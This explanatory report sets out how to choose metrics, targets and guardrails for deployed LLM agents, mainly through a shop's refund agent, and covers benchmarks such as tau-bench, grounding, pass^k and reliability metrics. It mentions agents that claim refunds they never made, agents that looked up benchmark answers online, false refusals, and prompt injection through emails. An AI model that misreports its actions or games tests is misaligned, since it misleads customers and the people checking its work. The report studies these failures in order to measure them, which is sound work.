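# How to choose evaluation metrics and guardrails for deployed LLM agents in different domains

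## What are deployed agents, metrics, guardrails and targets?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that powers a chatbot, that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. With these tools it can refund an order, renew a prescription or change a program's code, and the effects last after the conversation ends. Organisations now run agents in customer service, health care, finance, software development and public administration. Anyone who deploys one has to decide what to measure (the metrics), what values those measurements have to reach (the targets), and which checks outside the agent should be able to stop it (the guardrails).

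The line between chatbots and agents is partly a matter of convention. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what counts as an agent. It lists common features instead, describing systems that plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts software as an agent only if a language model controls its workflow, which excludes simple chatbots. So a program that answers "how long do I have to return a kettle?" from a shop's returns page is a chatbot, while one that looks up the order, works out whether the customer qualifies for a refund and pays it is an agent. The refund agent is a convenient example because it is small and handles money.

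### How a refund agent works

OpenAI lists three parts of an agent: a model, tools and instructions. The refund agent's instructions are the shop's returns policy and a description of the job, both in ordinary language. Its tools might be four programs that verify a customer's identity, look up an order, issue a refund and pass the case to an employee. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The shop's software runs the request and returns the result, so the model never accesses the payment system directly. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains this process to developers.

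Suppose a customer who has already logged in and passed the identity check wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04.

1. The shop's software sends the model the instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message.
2. The model outputs a tool call to look up the order.
3. The software runs the lookup and returns the result: the bottle arrived six days ago and the customer paid by credit card.
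4. With that result added to its input, the model outputs a question: does the customer want $54.04 back on the same card?
5. The customer agrees, and the model outputs a call to the refund tool with the order number, the item and the card. The software executes it and the money moves.
6. The software returns a confirmation, and the model writes a closing message.

The loop runs until the model replies without a tool call, an error occurs or the agent reaches its turn limit. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake such as opening the wrong order can carry through to the payment. The model's output also varies between runs, so an agent that handles a request correctly once may fail on the same request later.

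### What there is to measure

| What to measure | What a tester would check in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The answer | Whether the messages are clear, polite and consistent with the returns policy |
| The sequence of actions | Whether the identity check and the customer's consent came before the refund |
| The final state | Whether the database shows one refund, for the right amount, to the right card |
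| The cost | How many turns, how much computing and how many seconds the case took |
| The effect on the customer | Whether the money arrived and the customer had to contact the shop again |

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains an example test for such an agent, which covers the first four rows. The test checks that the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. This last property is called grounding, the degree to which sources or tool results support an agent's statements. To pass, the agent must also call the identity, refund and confirmation tools, refund no more than $100 and finish within ten turns, and the database must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. The effect on the customer is harder to measure before release, because no real customer has used the agent yet. A shop learns it later from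 complaints, repeat contacts and comparisons between versions.

Evaluators take more than one of these measurements because they can disagree. For example, an agent may write that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. This is a hallucinated action, a false claim to have done something, and a grader who reads only the conversation will miss it.

Checking only the database can also miss failures. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop and airline in which a language model plays the customer. The water bottle example comes from one of their tasks. The agent passes if the final database matches the single correct outcome and its messages contain the figures the customer wanted. A correct final state is necessary but not sufficient for success in these tasks because, as the researchers acknowledge, an agent can pass after issuing the return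 without the customer's explicit consent, which the shop's policy requires.

Checking every step, by contrast, can fail an agent that did the job correctly. Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed order of tool calls are brittle because agents regularly reach a correct result by routes the designers had not foreseen, and it generally recommends grading the result rather than the path. That seems right for most of the refund agent's path, since it doesn't matter whether the agent read the policy before or after the order. But the shop owes the customer the identity and consent steps whatever the outcome, so a test has to check for them directly.

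There are three kinds of grader: rule-based checks, LLM judges and human experts. A rule-based check is fixed code that, for example, compares the refund amount with the order price. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. An LLM judge is a language model that grades work against written criteria. It can assess tone or clarity at scale, but its grades can vary between runs and need checking against human grades. Human experts remain the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive. A sensible refund test would probably use code to check the database and an LLM judge to assess tone, with people reviewing a sample of both.

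### From metrics to targets and guardrails

A metric is a defined quantity computed from an agent's answers, actions or effects. An obvious example is task success, the share of tasks that end in the required result. To measure it, evaluators must first decide what result each task requires. If a customer asks for a refund a year after the deadline and the policy allows no exceptions, the agent succeeds by declining. A shop that counted only completed refunds as successes would give the agent a higher score for breaking the policy.

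A target is the value a metric must reach for the shop to release the agent or keep it in use, such as 95% task success. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) compares such a threshold to the passing mark in an exam. It rejects a single mark for every application because a medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service.

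Some failures should not be offset by good scores elsewhere. Anthropic distinguishes weighted scoring, in which the combined score has to clear a threshold, from scoring in which every grader must pass. Under weighted scoring, the refund agent could pay the wrong person and still pass because its reply was warm and quick. A hard gate is a target that no other score can offset, often zero observed failures. For the refund agent, the natural hard gate is that no test case ends with a payment to the wrong person.

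A guardrail is a check outside the agent's judgment that blocks, changes or holds an input, answer or action. For example, the refund tool's code might reject any amount above $100. This limit prevents such refunds whatever the model outputs, whereas a metric would only count them.

OpenAI includes guardrails among an agent's instructions, but this report does not count an instruction forbidding large refunds as a guardrail, because it works only as far as the model follows it. IMDA advises organisations to consider fixed rules in the software over instructions to the model, especially for riskier actions. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in a rule, such as harmful language, where a second model may do better. The simulated businesses of Yao and colleagues use both software rules and written instructions. A tool returns an error if the agent enters a payment method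 that is not in the customer's profile, but the airline's baggage allowances appear only in the written policy, and the agent itself has to enter the number of bags the passenger must pay for.

Guardrails can sit in front of the model, around a tool call, or between the final answer and the customer, and the position matters. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that when several agents work in a chain in OpenAI's software, input checks run only for the first agent. It recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect, which for the shop is the refund tool.

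Three more terms describe the limits on an agent:

- **Scope** is the set of topics and tasks the agent is meant to handle. For the refund agent that is returns and refunds. A question about the height of the Empire State Building, OpenAI's example of an off-topic query, falls outside it.
- **A permission check** tests whether this agent, acting for this user, may read this data or take this action. A customer who asks for a refund on a neighbour's order makes a request that is within scope and should still fail the permission check.
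- **Escalation** means handing a case or decision from the agent to a person. OpenAI names two main occasions for it: repeated failure, for instance when the agent still cannot make out what the customer wants after several attempts, and high-risk actions such as large refunds.

A guardrail can itself trigger an escalation. For example, the shop's software may pause before any refund over $100 and wait for an employee. The model can still output the tool call, but the software won't issue the refund until the employee approves it.

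A guardrail makes errors of its own, so it needs its own metrics. Suppose the shop adds a fraud check and tries it on 1,000 refund requests, 20 of them fraudulent. The check stops 15 fraudulent requests and 49 of the 980 honest ones, and sends them to an employee. Its miss rate, the share of unacceptable cases that it lets through, is 5 in 20, or 25%. Its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly stops, is 49 in 980, or 5%. Because most requests are honest, even this 5% rate means that 49 of the 64 requests sent to the employee are honest. Fewer customers now get a prompt refund, although the agent itself has not changed. IMDA describes testing such a component both alone and by running the whole application with and without it.

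### Testing a model, an application and an agent in use

Much of the published evidence on agents comes from benchmarks, which *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines as curated sets of tasks with expected outputs. IMDA divides a benchmark into a dataset, a metric and an evaluator, which correspond to an exam's question paper, marking scale and examiner. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), recent benchmarks for customer-service agents combine a simulated user, a set of tools, a database, a written policy and tasks that exercise the policy.

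When a developer publishes a model's score on such a benchmark, the score belongs to that model in an invented shop, with the benchmark's tools and policy. It helps a real shop to draw up a shortlist of models. The shop's own agent, however, is the model together with the shop's instructions, tools, order data and guardrails, and any of these can fail. The surrounding software and the test itself can also move a score a long way. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. After staff fixed faults in the tasks and the grading and gave the model less restrictive surrounding software, the same model scored 95%. (They made these changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.)

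A test of the whole application runs everything the customer would encounter. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) noted that much testing still focused on model safety, although connecting a model to existing data and systems adds points of failure. The Singapore foundation's pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms to work on that gap. An application can do well in a test of the whole system despite an internal fault. For example, the refund agent might retrieve last year's returns policy and still give the right answer because the relevant deadline hasn't changed. Inspecting the retrieved document would expose the problem before a policy change leads to a wrong answer.

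Tests before release and monitoring in use also serve different purposes. The shop can repeat a test after every change of model or wording without risk to customers, and it knows the right result of each case in advance. But the test covers only the cases somebody thought of, and Anthropic cautions that it can create false confidence if it does not match real usage. Monitoring the live agent also covers requests nobody anticipated, but by then any mistake has already reached a customer. The right result is also often unknown. If the logs contain a refused return, for example, someone still has to work out whether the agent should have refused it. IMDA recommends a gradual release, with monitoring and further testing afterwards, because both the model and its surroundings can change.

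### Two agents with the same score

Two candidate agents for the shop could each succeed in 95% of refund cases but fail in different ways. One asks the customer for the order number again and eventually passes the case to an employee, while the other pays the wrong person. At 10,000 requests a month, each produces about 500 failures. The first agent's failures take up staff time and irritate 500 customers. The second agent's failures send about $27,000 a month to the wrong people, if the typical refund is the price of the water bottle, and leave 500 customers waiting for their money. Both agents have the same task success rate, so measuring it more precisely would not reveal this difference.

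The example is artificial, but payment errors are a common kind of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and used an LLM judge to look for breaches of four rules. Incorrect charges or refunds were the most common breach across all the models. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and severe breaches were rare.

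Weighting failures by their severity does not entirely solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the rate of violations by their average severity and subtracting the product from one. Even if every wrong payment counts as maximally severe, the agent that pays the wrong person still gets 0.95. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average. Instead, they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. With a hard gate of zero payments to the wrong person, the shop could release the agent that asks again, provided it meets the other targets, but not the agent that pays the wrong person, even though both reach 95%.

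## How do the risks of a use determine what to measure?

The shop could tell its two refund agents apart only because it counted payments to the wrong person. That metric comes from asking what can go wrong when an agent issues refunds. If the same model summarised patients' records or screened job applicants, it would need different metrics, because it would fail in other ways and hurt other people.

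### From a use to a list of metrics

Getting from a use to a list of metrics takes five steps:

1. Describe the situations in which people will use the agent.
2. Name what can go wrong in each.
3. Rate the severity and likelihood of each failure, and set the minor ones aside.
4. Choose a metric for every risk that remains.
5. Choose test cases that could bring out the failure and a grader that can recognise it.

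For the second step, IMDA's Starter Kit lists the five risks that IMDA considers most common in companies' LLM applications: hallucination and inaccuracy (statements that are wrong about the world or about a source such as a company policy), bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs meant to override an application's safety mechanisms).

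IMDA illustrates the first three steps with a medical chatbot for internal use. Its two usage scenarios are summarising a patient's medical history and giving triage advice, or advice on what level of care a patient needs. A summary may omit key information or include a condition the patient never had. Triage advice may rest on a misdiagnosis or systematically recommend a lower level of care for certain demographic groups. IMDA considers data leakage and adversarial prompts less of a concern because the chatbot is not public-facing.

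A risk's severity depends on the stakes of the domain, who is affected, whether outsiders can use the application, and which other systems it connects to. Its likelihood rises when nobody reviews the output or there is too much to review properly, when tasks are complex or input is open-ended, and when fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards.

An organisation can narrow the list of risks by taking a comprehensive framework, often one with links to regulations, and rating every entry for its own use. Or it can start by asking what matters to the deployer and the people affected, and leave frameworks until later. IMDA says that starting from a framework gives more reassurance in high-stakes uses, while starting from people's concerns is often faster but may need justifying afterwards. With a long framework, the organisation can overlook a risk specific to its use, and if it relies on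 people's concerns, it can miss a risk that nobody it consults has heard of. For an agent that could do serious harm, it's probably worth using both methods.

The start-up CREX, whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, followed similar steps but produced a different list of risks. It put wrong figures first, as the hospital might, and left out bias. It also gave priority to leaks of clients' data and to manipulation, because someone might prompt the system to report zero emissions.

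The choice of metric comes next. IMDA asks that a metric measure the quality in question directly, fit the available test data and reflect what the organisation values. For long answers it suggests splitting the text into separate claims and computing two ratios:

- Precision = accurate claims in the output ÷ all claims in the output
- Completeness = accurate claims in the output ÷ all claims in the expected output

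Suppose a clinician lists ten facts that a patient summary should contain, and a chatbot writes a summary with eight claims, seven of which are on the list. If the eighth is wrong, precision is 7/8, or 88%, and completeness is 7/10, or 70%. A fabricated condition lowers precision and a missing allergy lowers completeness, so a hospital that worries about both needs both metrics.

Testing triage for bias requires different test cases. IMDA describes perturbation testing, in which testers change one attribute and hold everything else fixed. The hospital could write pairs of cases with identical symptoms but a different sex or ethnicity. A script could compare the recommended levels of care, but comparing the summaries would require an LLM judge or a clinician. IMDA suggests starting with 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases as the risk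 rises.

One reason to keep a separate metric for each risk is that a change can reduce one risk and increase another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small open models, with 30 cases for each type of task. Prompts with stricter output rules improved data extraction in both models. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of cases in which Qwen 2.5 7B met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 to 9. The models are old and the samples small, so the size of the drop won't carry over to current systems, but the study shows how an average across tasks could hide such a loss.

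Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, proposes deciding everything that will be measured before anyone changes the system. The method turns stakeholders' goals and unacceptable outcomes into "acceptance contracts", each with its own measurement. In Liang's example, an assistant that answers employees' policy questions must reduce the load on support staff, but a version that does this and cites more unsupported sources may not go live. Liang reports no trial of the method, so it is unclear whether it prevents more failures than ordinary development.

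### What acting adds

A clinician can discard a bad summary, but a hospital system that also books the appointments it recommends can cause harm through its actions. IMDA's framework for agentic AI lists five kinds of harm from such actions: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. Its examples of erroneous actions include an appointment booked for the wrong date. With agents, a data breach can involve wrongly changing sensitive data as well as revealing it.

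The framework also lists factors that raise the impact or likelihood of a risk. Impact is greater when an agent can reach more sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are harder to undo. Likelihood grows with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the number of agents that interact. Access to external systems raises both, since an agent can leak data to an outside service and can also pick up malicious instructions from one.

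Most of these factors suggest something to measure. The factors below are IMDA's, and the questions and metrics illustrate how a hospital might apply them.

| Risk factor | Question about the booking agent | A metric that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of data | Can it open every patient's record, or only the current patient's? | Share of cases in which it opens a record it does not need |
| Reach of tools | Can it only read the calendar, or also change it? | Share of bookings with the right patient, clinic and date |
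| Reversibility | Can staff undo the action before it affects anyone? | Number of irreversible actions without staff approval |
| Autonomy | Does it follow a fixed triage procedure or choose its own steps? | Share of cases in which it skips a required step |
| Exposure to outsiders | Does it read referral emails from other organisations? | Share of malicious instructions in emails that it follows |

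Dayos, a company that automates business software, used similar factors to decide how much its own IT support agent may do. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets and access requests, and a sample of these is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

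Dayos classes everything in the automatic tier as fully reversible, which seems too generous. An administrator can revoke access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but that person will still know whatever they read. A reversibility rating should cover the consequences of an action as well as the action itself, and a company whose agent grants access automatically would benefit from counting access given to the wrong person separately from other mistakes.

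For testing before release, IMDA recommends four kinds of check on agents:

- Task execution: does the agent complete the task accurately?
- Policy compliance: does it follow the procedure and seek human approval when it has to?
- Tool calling: does it call the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order?
- Robustness: how does it respond to errors and unusual cases?

As with the refund agent, a test of step order should cover only the steps that must come first, such as confirming the patient's identity before opening a record.

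### What 17 deployers chose to measure

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which involved 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, shows how organisations made these choices. AI Verify Foundation admitted only applications that were live or about to go live, and required an outside organisation to test them. Of the 17 applications, 12 served the deployer's own staff and five served the public. A person reviewed the output as part of the work in 12 of the 17.

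Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers tested for some of them in the time available. In the foundation's tally, inaccuracy (including incomplete or unstable output) appears for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of sector rules or compliance requirements appear for nine each, reputational damage and unfair bias for five each, security and improper data disclosure for three each, and insufficient transparency towards users for one. The foundation links the high count for inaccuracy to the applications' most common functions, which were summarising documents, answering from retrieved sources and extracting data.

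Five of the pairings show how differently deployers turned a risk into a number:

| Deployer and application | Risk | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered: drafts emails to wealth-management clients | Inaccuracy and lack of robustness | Rate of hallucinations and contradictions; similarity between drafts from identical inputs |
| Changi Airport: answers travellers' questions | False refusals | Share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered |
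| MIND Interview: screens job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups, by sex, race and both together |
| Tookitaki: assists anti-money-laundering staff | Inaccuracy | Presence and correctness of key amounts, dates, names and instructions |
| Synapxe: answers health questions | Unsafe content | Points for how well the chatbot blocked requests that its policy forbids |

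The airport and Synapxe metrics trade off against each other. A chatbot that refused everything would block every forbidden request but be useless to a traveller looking for a gate, so a public chatbot needs to be measured on both. MIND Interview's combined ratio matters because a tool can select men and women at similar rates overall and still reject women of one ethnic group much more often.

Testers rarely found ready-made benchmarks suitable for risks that depended on the deployer's own documents. They ran simulations for ten applications, wrote use-specific test data for nine, ran adversarial tests on seven and used standard benchmarks for five. Most worked with a few hundred test cases, and 13 of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding or generating relevant data. Testers used LLM judges and human reviewers in 13 or 14 evaluations each (the report's table and text differ by one).

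The pilot provides little evidence about agents, because only three of the applications used an LLM to direct an agentic workflow and none of the metrics in the table measures whether an action was correct. AI Verify Foundation and IMDA also chose not to see the test results, so the pilot shows what deployers and testers thought worth measuring, but not whether the applications did well or whether good scores led to fewer problems in use.

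### Validity

A metric has construct validity if it measures the property it is named for. It can lack this validity even when it is calculated correctly and gives the same number every time. For example, Standard Chartered's similarity score can show that an application produces consistent drafts, but those drafts could all contain the same error.

AI Verify Foundation gives two more examples. The first is "faithfulness", which can mean that the source supports an answer or merely that the source does not contradict it. If the refund agent promises the money within three days and the policy doesn't mention timing, the promise fails under the first definition but passes under the second. The second example is a summary of a colonoscopy report that omits the number of polyps. A score that weights every claim equally may still be high, even though the omission can make the summary worthless.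 The completeness ratio has the same weakness, since a summary with nine of ten facts scores 90% whichever fact is missing. To address this, a hospital can ask clinicians which omissions should fail a summary outright.

Published benchmarks often leave this connection unexamined. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which matters more to a deployer than to a researcher. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers' agreement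 on a sample of 46 papers was moderate and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

An agent benchmark can be invalid because of its tasks as well as its grading. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and whether a passing grade means that it completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws of the first kind and seven of the second. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent passes them if it does nothing and leaves the database unchanged. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026),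 τ-bench Verified now corrects dozens of invalid tasks. A deployer can easily run a do-nothing agent through its own tests to see whether it scores well, which would mean that the tests are measuring something other than competence.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, apply the severity-and-likelihood method to benchmarks themselves. They studied 26 benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, along with 196 precautions. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points when its makers' precautions reduce the risk, which is severity times likelihood. For example, letting developers run a benchmark without limit has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls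 from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

BenchRisk converts the points to a scale from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity (whether the scores stay meaningful over time). The benchmarks' averages ranged from 13 to 74, and all 26 had significant risk on at least one dimension. Most scored poorly on longevity, largely because academic researchers publish their test questions and developers can then train on them. Sixteen of the 26 had no precaution against defining their task more broadly than their test cases could cover, which matters more for validity than the low longevity scores do.

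BenchRisk's scores rest on judgment. When five of the researchers rated one benchmark separately, they agreed only moderately, and the top-scoring benchmark, AILuminate, shares an author with BenchRisk. BenchRisk also omits failures specific to benchmarks that use simulators, a serious gap for agents because customer-service benchmarks depend on simulated users. The list of failures is probably more useful to a deployer than the ranking, because it provides questions to ask before relying on somebody else's benchmark.

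### Whose risks are on the list?

Valid metrics for every listed risk help little if the list is skewed. The deployer usually writes the list and may focus on risks to itself. IMDA's wording gives some support to this concern. It says that organisations generally class a risk as material if faulty output has reputational or legal implications, and it mentions people's safety and life opportunities afterwards, as "other common considerations". In the pilot, reputational damage appears as a risk for five applications and insufficient transparency towards users for one. IMDA ranks data leakage lower for the medical chatbot because the chatbot is internal, but a patient may care a good deal about which hospital employees can read their file.

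IMDA's severity factors include the impact on people who never use the application, such as patients whose doctor uses it, and give extra weight to children, elderly people, disabled people and emotionally vulnerable people. The approach that starts from concerns explicitly includes those of affected stakeholders. IMDA also recommends simple tests for risks that seem immaterial, such as leaks from internal applications, and suggests involving people who have experienced a harm, such as discrimination, in probing for it. AI Verify Foundation's overview of the testing programme that succeeded the pilot adds a lack of human oversight or recourse to the list of risks.

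This reply is only partly convincing, because the guidelines are voluntary and the deployer still does the rating. More expertise would not settle the matter either. *LITMUS* (2026) points out that two equally informed experts can disagree about whether a risk applies to a use when they differ over which harms count. An overlooked risk is also hard to notice later. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) warns that a risk nobody identified gets no metric, which leaves a false impression of the assessment's quality.

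Some of the correction can be built into the metric. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has evaluators use a seven-point scale to rate how likely a reply is to harm the particular user who receives it, and rate the severity of the harm separately. Advice to take on a large debt gets the highest rating for likelihood of harm if the user has no income. A bank that tested the same advice only for accuracy and regulatory compliance might miss this risk.

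## How is it measured whether an agent does its task correctly, and does so every time?

Deployers in the Singapore pilot named inaccuracy more often than any other risk. For an agent, inaccuracy includes wrong actions as well as wrong statements. Testers can compare the final state with the required one, check the tool calls, score how closely the agent followed a written procedure, or compare the agent's claims with its actions. An agent that passes one of these checks can still fail another.

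### Four ways to check one attempt

To check the final state, a tester resets the database to a known starting point, lets the agent run and compares the result with the state the task requires. It helps to compare the whole database, because checking only the refund record would miss another order that the agent cancelled by mistake. Even a full comparison misses errors that don't change the database, such as reading another customer's address out to the caller.

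The comparison is accurate only if the answer key is correct. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard where Rabanser and colleagues publish their results, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. It also shows that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 without known faults. Some of that gap may be because the remaining tasks are easier.

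If the task ends in an answer, the tester compares the answer with a reference, but the format of the reply can distort the score. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) had an old model, Llama 2 13B, label 100 texts as positive or negative. Its score rose from 58% to 91% when they extracted the label from each reply before comparing it. An agent can also copy a correct answer instead of working it out. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, the Princeton researchers found many cases of agents looking up the answers in online copies of the benchmark, and they have since blocked access to common hosts of these copies.

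Checking tool calls means comparing them with a reference list. Arora and colleagues pair each call the agent made with a call on the list and compute two ratios:

- Precision = matched calls ÷ all calls the agent made
- Recall = matched calls ÷ all calls on the list

Suppose the list of expected calls contains an identity check, an order lookup and a refund, and the agent makes those three calls plus an unnecessary fourth. Recall is 100% and precision is 75%. Both scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. If only the tool names have to match, a refund of $540.40 counts as a match for one of $54.04. Forbidden calls are simpler to test, since code can compare every call with a list of permitted or banned tools.

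Agents often find valid routes that a reference list omits, so the software of Arora and colleagues accepts several routes and scores the agent against the one that fits best. They acknowledge that this measure is optimistic. Even a perfect match doesn't prove success, because the agent may make all the right calls and then ignore the results. If the list doesn't specify an order, the comparison also can't show, for example, that the agent issued a refund before checking the customer's identity.

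Checking whether an agent followed a written procedure usually requires judging the whole record of a run. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and required it to quote the evidence for any breach. Reading the whole record can catch failures that did no harm in that run. In their example, an airline agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, but someone who guessed a reference could get through the same way.

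Many steps in a procedure apply only to some cases, so the measured rate of compliance depends on which cases are counted. Suppose the shop's policy requires a photo of any item that arrived damaged, and 10 of 100 test conversations involve damage. If the agent asks for the photo in six of those 10, then 96% of all conversations contain no breach of the rule, but the agent followed it in only 60% of the conversations where it applied. Neither figure measures whether the policy was sensible or whether the customer got the money.

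In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a right answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success if the system detects that its reasoning lacks support and stops or asks for human review. The first rule is hard to apply because, as they note, the reasoning a model writes out may not match the process that produced its answer.

To flag hallucinated actions, a tester lists every action the agent claims to have taken and looks for a matching successful tool call. For example, "I've refunded $54.04 to your card" needs a refund call with that amount and card, and a confirmation from the payment system. Arora and colleagues warn that a judge may accept a task because it looks complete, even when the final state is missing or contradictory. Their software therefore never lets a judge overrule a check of the real state, and it leaves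 a case unscored if the log lacks the necessary data. The test misses actions the agent never mentioned, such as a second refund. Promises such as "a colleague will call you tomorrow" need a separate check that the agent created a request for the call.

### Grounding

Agents also make statements about policies, prices and records. To measure their grounding, a tester takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
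2. For each claim, search the documents and tool results that the agent received.
3. Mark the claim as supported only if something there backs it up.
4. Divide the supported claims by all the claims.

Suppose the refund agent writes that the customer has 30 days to return the bottle, that the refund goes to the original card, that return postage is free, and that the money arrives within three days. The retrieved policy supports the first three claims but doesn't mention how long the refund takes, so grounding is 3/4, or 75%.

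The grounding score doesn't measure whether the claims are true or whether the answer is complete. If the shop has since cut the return period to 14 days and the agent retrieved the old page, grounding is still 75%, although the first claim is now false. The three-day promise might be true and still lower the score. An answer that mentions only the original card scores 100%, even if it omits that the customer's deadline is tonight.

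For regulated work such as banking, Arora and colleagues add checks that fixed code can run. These test whether the agent retrieved enough evidence and kept it to the end, whether the documents were current on the day of the decision, and whether the user was allowed to see them. Other checks cover the citations, the numbers, and whether the agent declined to answer exactly when the question was unanswerable. The check for current documents would catch the outdated returns page if the shop keeps a dated record of its documents.

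The grounding score also depends on how finely the tester splits the answer. "We'll refund $54.04 to your card by Friday" could count as one unsupported claim, or as three claims, two of them supported. Other ways of scoring answers against sources are no less ambiguous. Arora and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 100 questions about Nvidia's 2023 annual filing at 38% by checking the first number in each answer, and at 83% with an LLM judge. The number check can reject a correct figure in different units, and the judge was from the same model family as the model it graded, so neither score is clearly the correct one.

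### Succeeding every time

All these measures score a single attempt, but an agent's results vary between runs. τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure consistency. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

Consider two agents that each succeed in 90% of attempts:

- Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, independently each time. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.
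- Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Its pass^8 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 90%.

Both agents fail equally often. The shop can identify the kind of request that agent B always fails and send it to an employee, whereas agent A might fail on any request. But a customer whose request is in the tenth that agent B fails gains nothing by trying again, while a second attempt with agent A would probably work. A shop that reports a high pass^k should therefore also check which customers' requests always fail.

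To estimate pass^k for one task from n runs with c successes, testers divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 60%. The tester has to reset the database between runs, or the customer will already have the refund when the second run starts.

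Developers often publish a different metric, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For agent A, pass@8 is almost 100%. The metric suits a programmer who can try eight versions of a program and keep one that works. It doesn't suit a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the shop can't issue the same refund eight times and choose the best result.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a vendor's study of 18 models, reports pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five runs, on routine business tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 52%, and about 60% under the most generous scoring, so inconsistency explains only a small part of the shortfall. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and OpenAI has since replaced it, so the gap between the two scores is more useful than the scores themselves.

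### Twelve reliability metrics

Pass^k combines ability and consistency in one number. Rabanser and colleagues try to measure reliability separately from ability. They take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and define twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Their paper first circulated in February 2026 and then appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

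| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by distribution | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by sequence | Whether runs take the actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resource | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
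| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
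| Predictability | Brier score | Closeness of confidence to the result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

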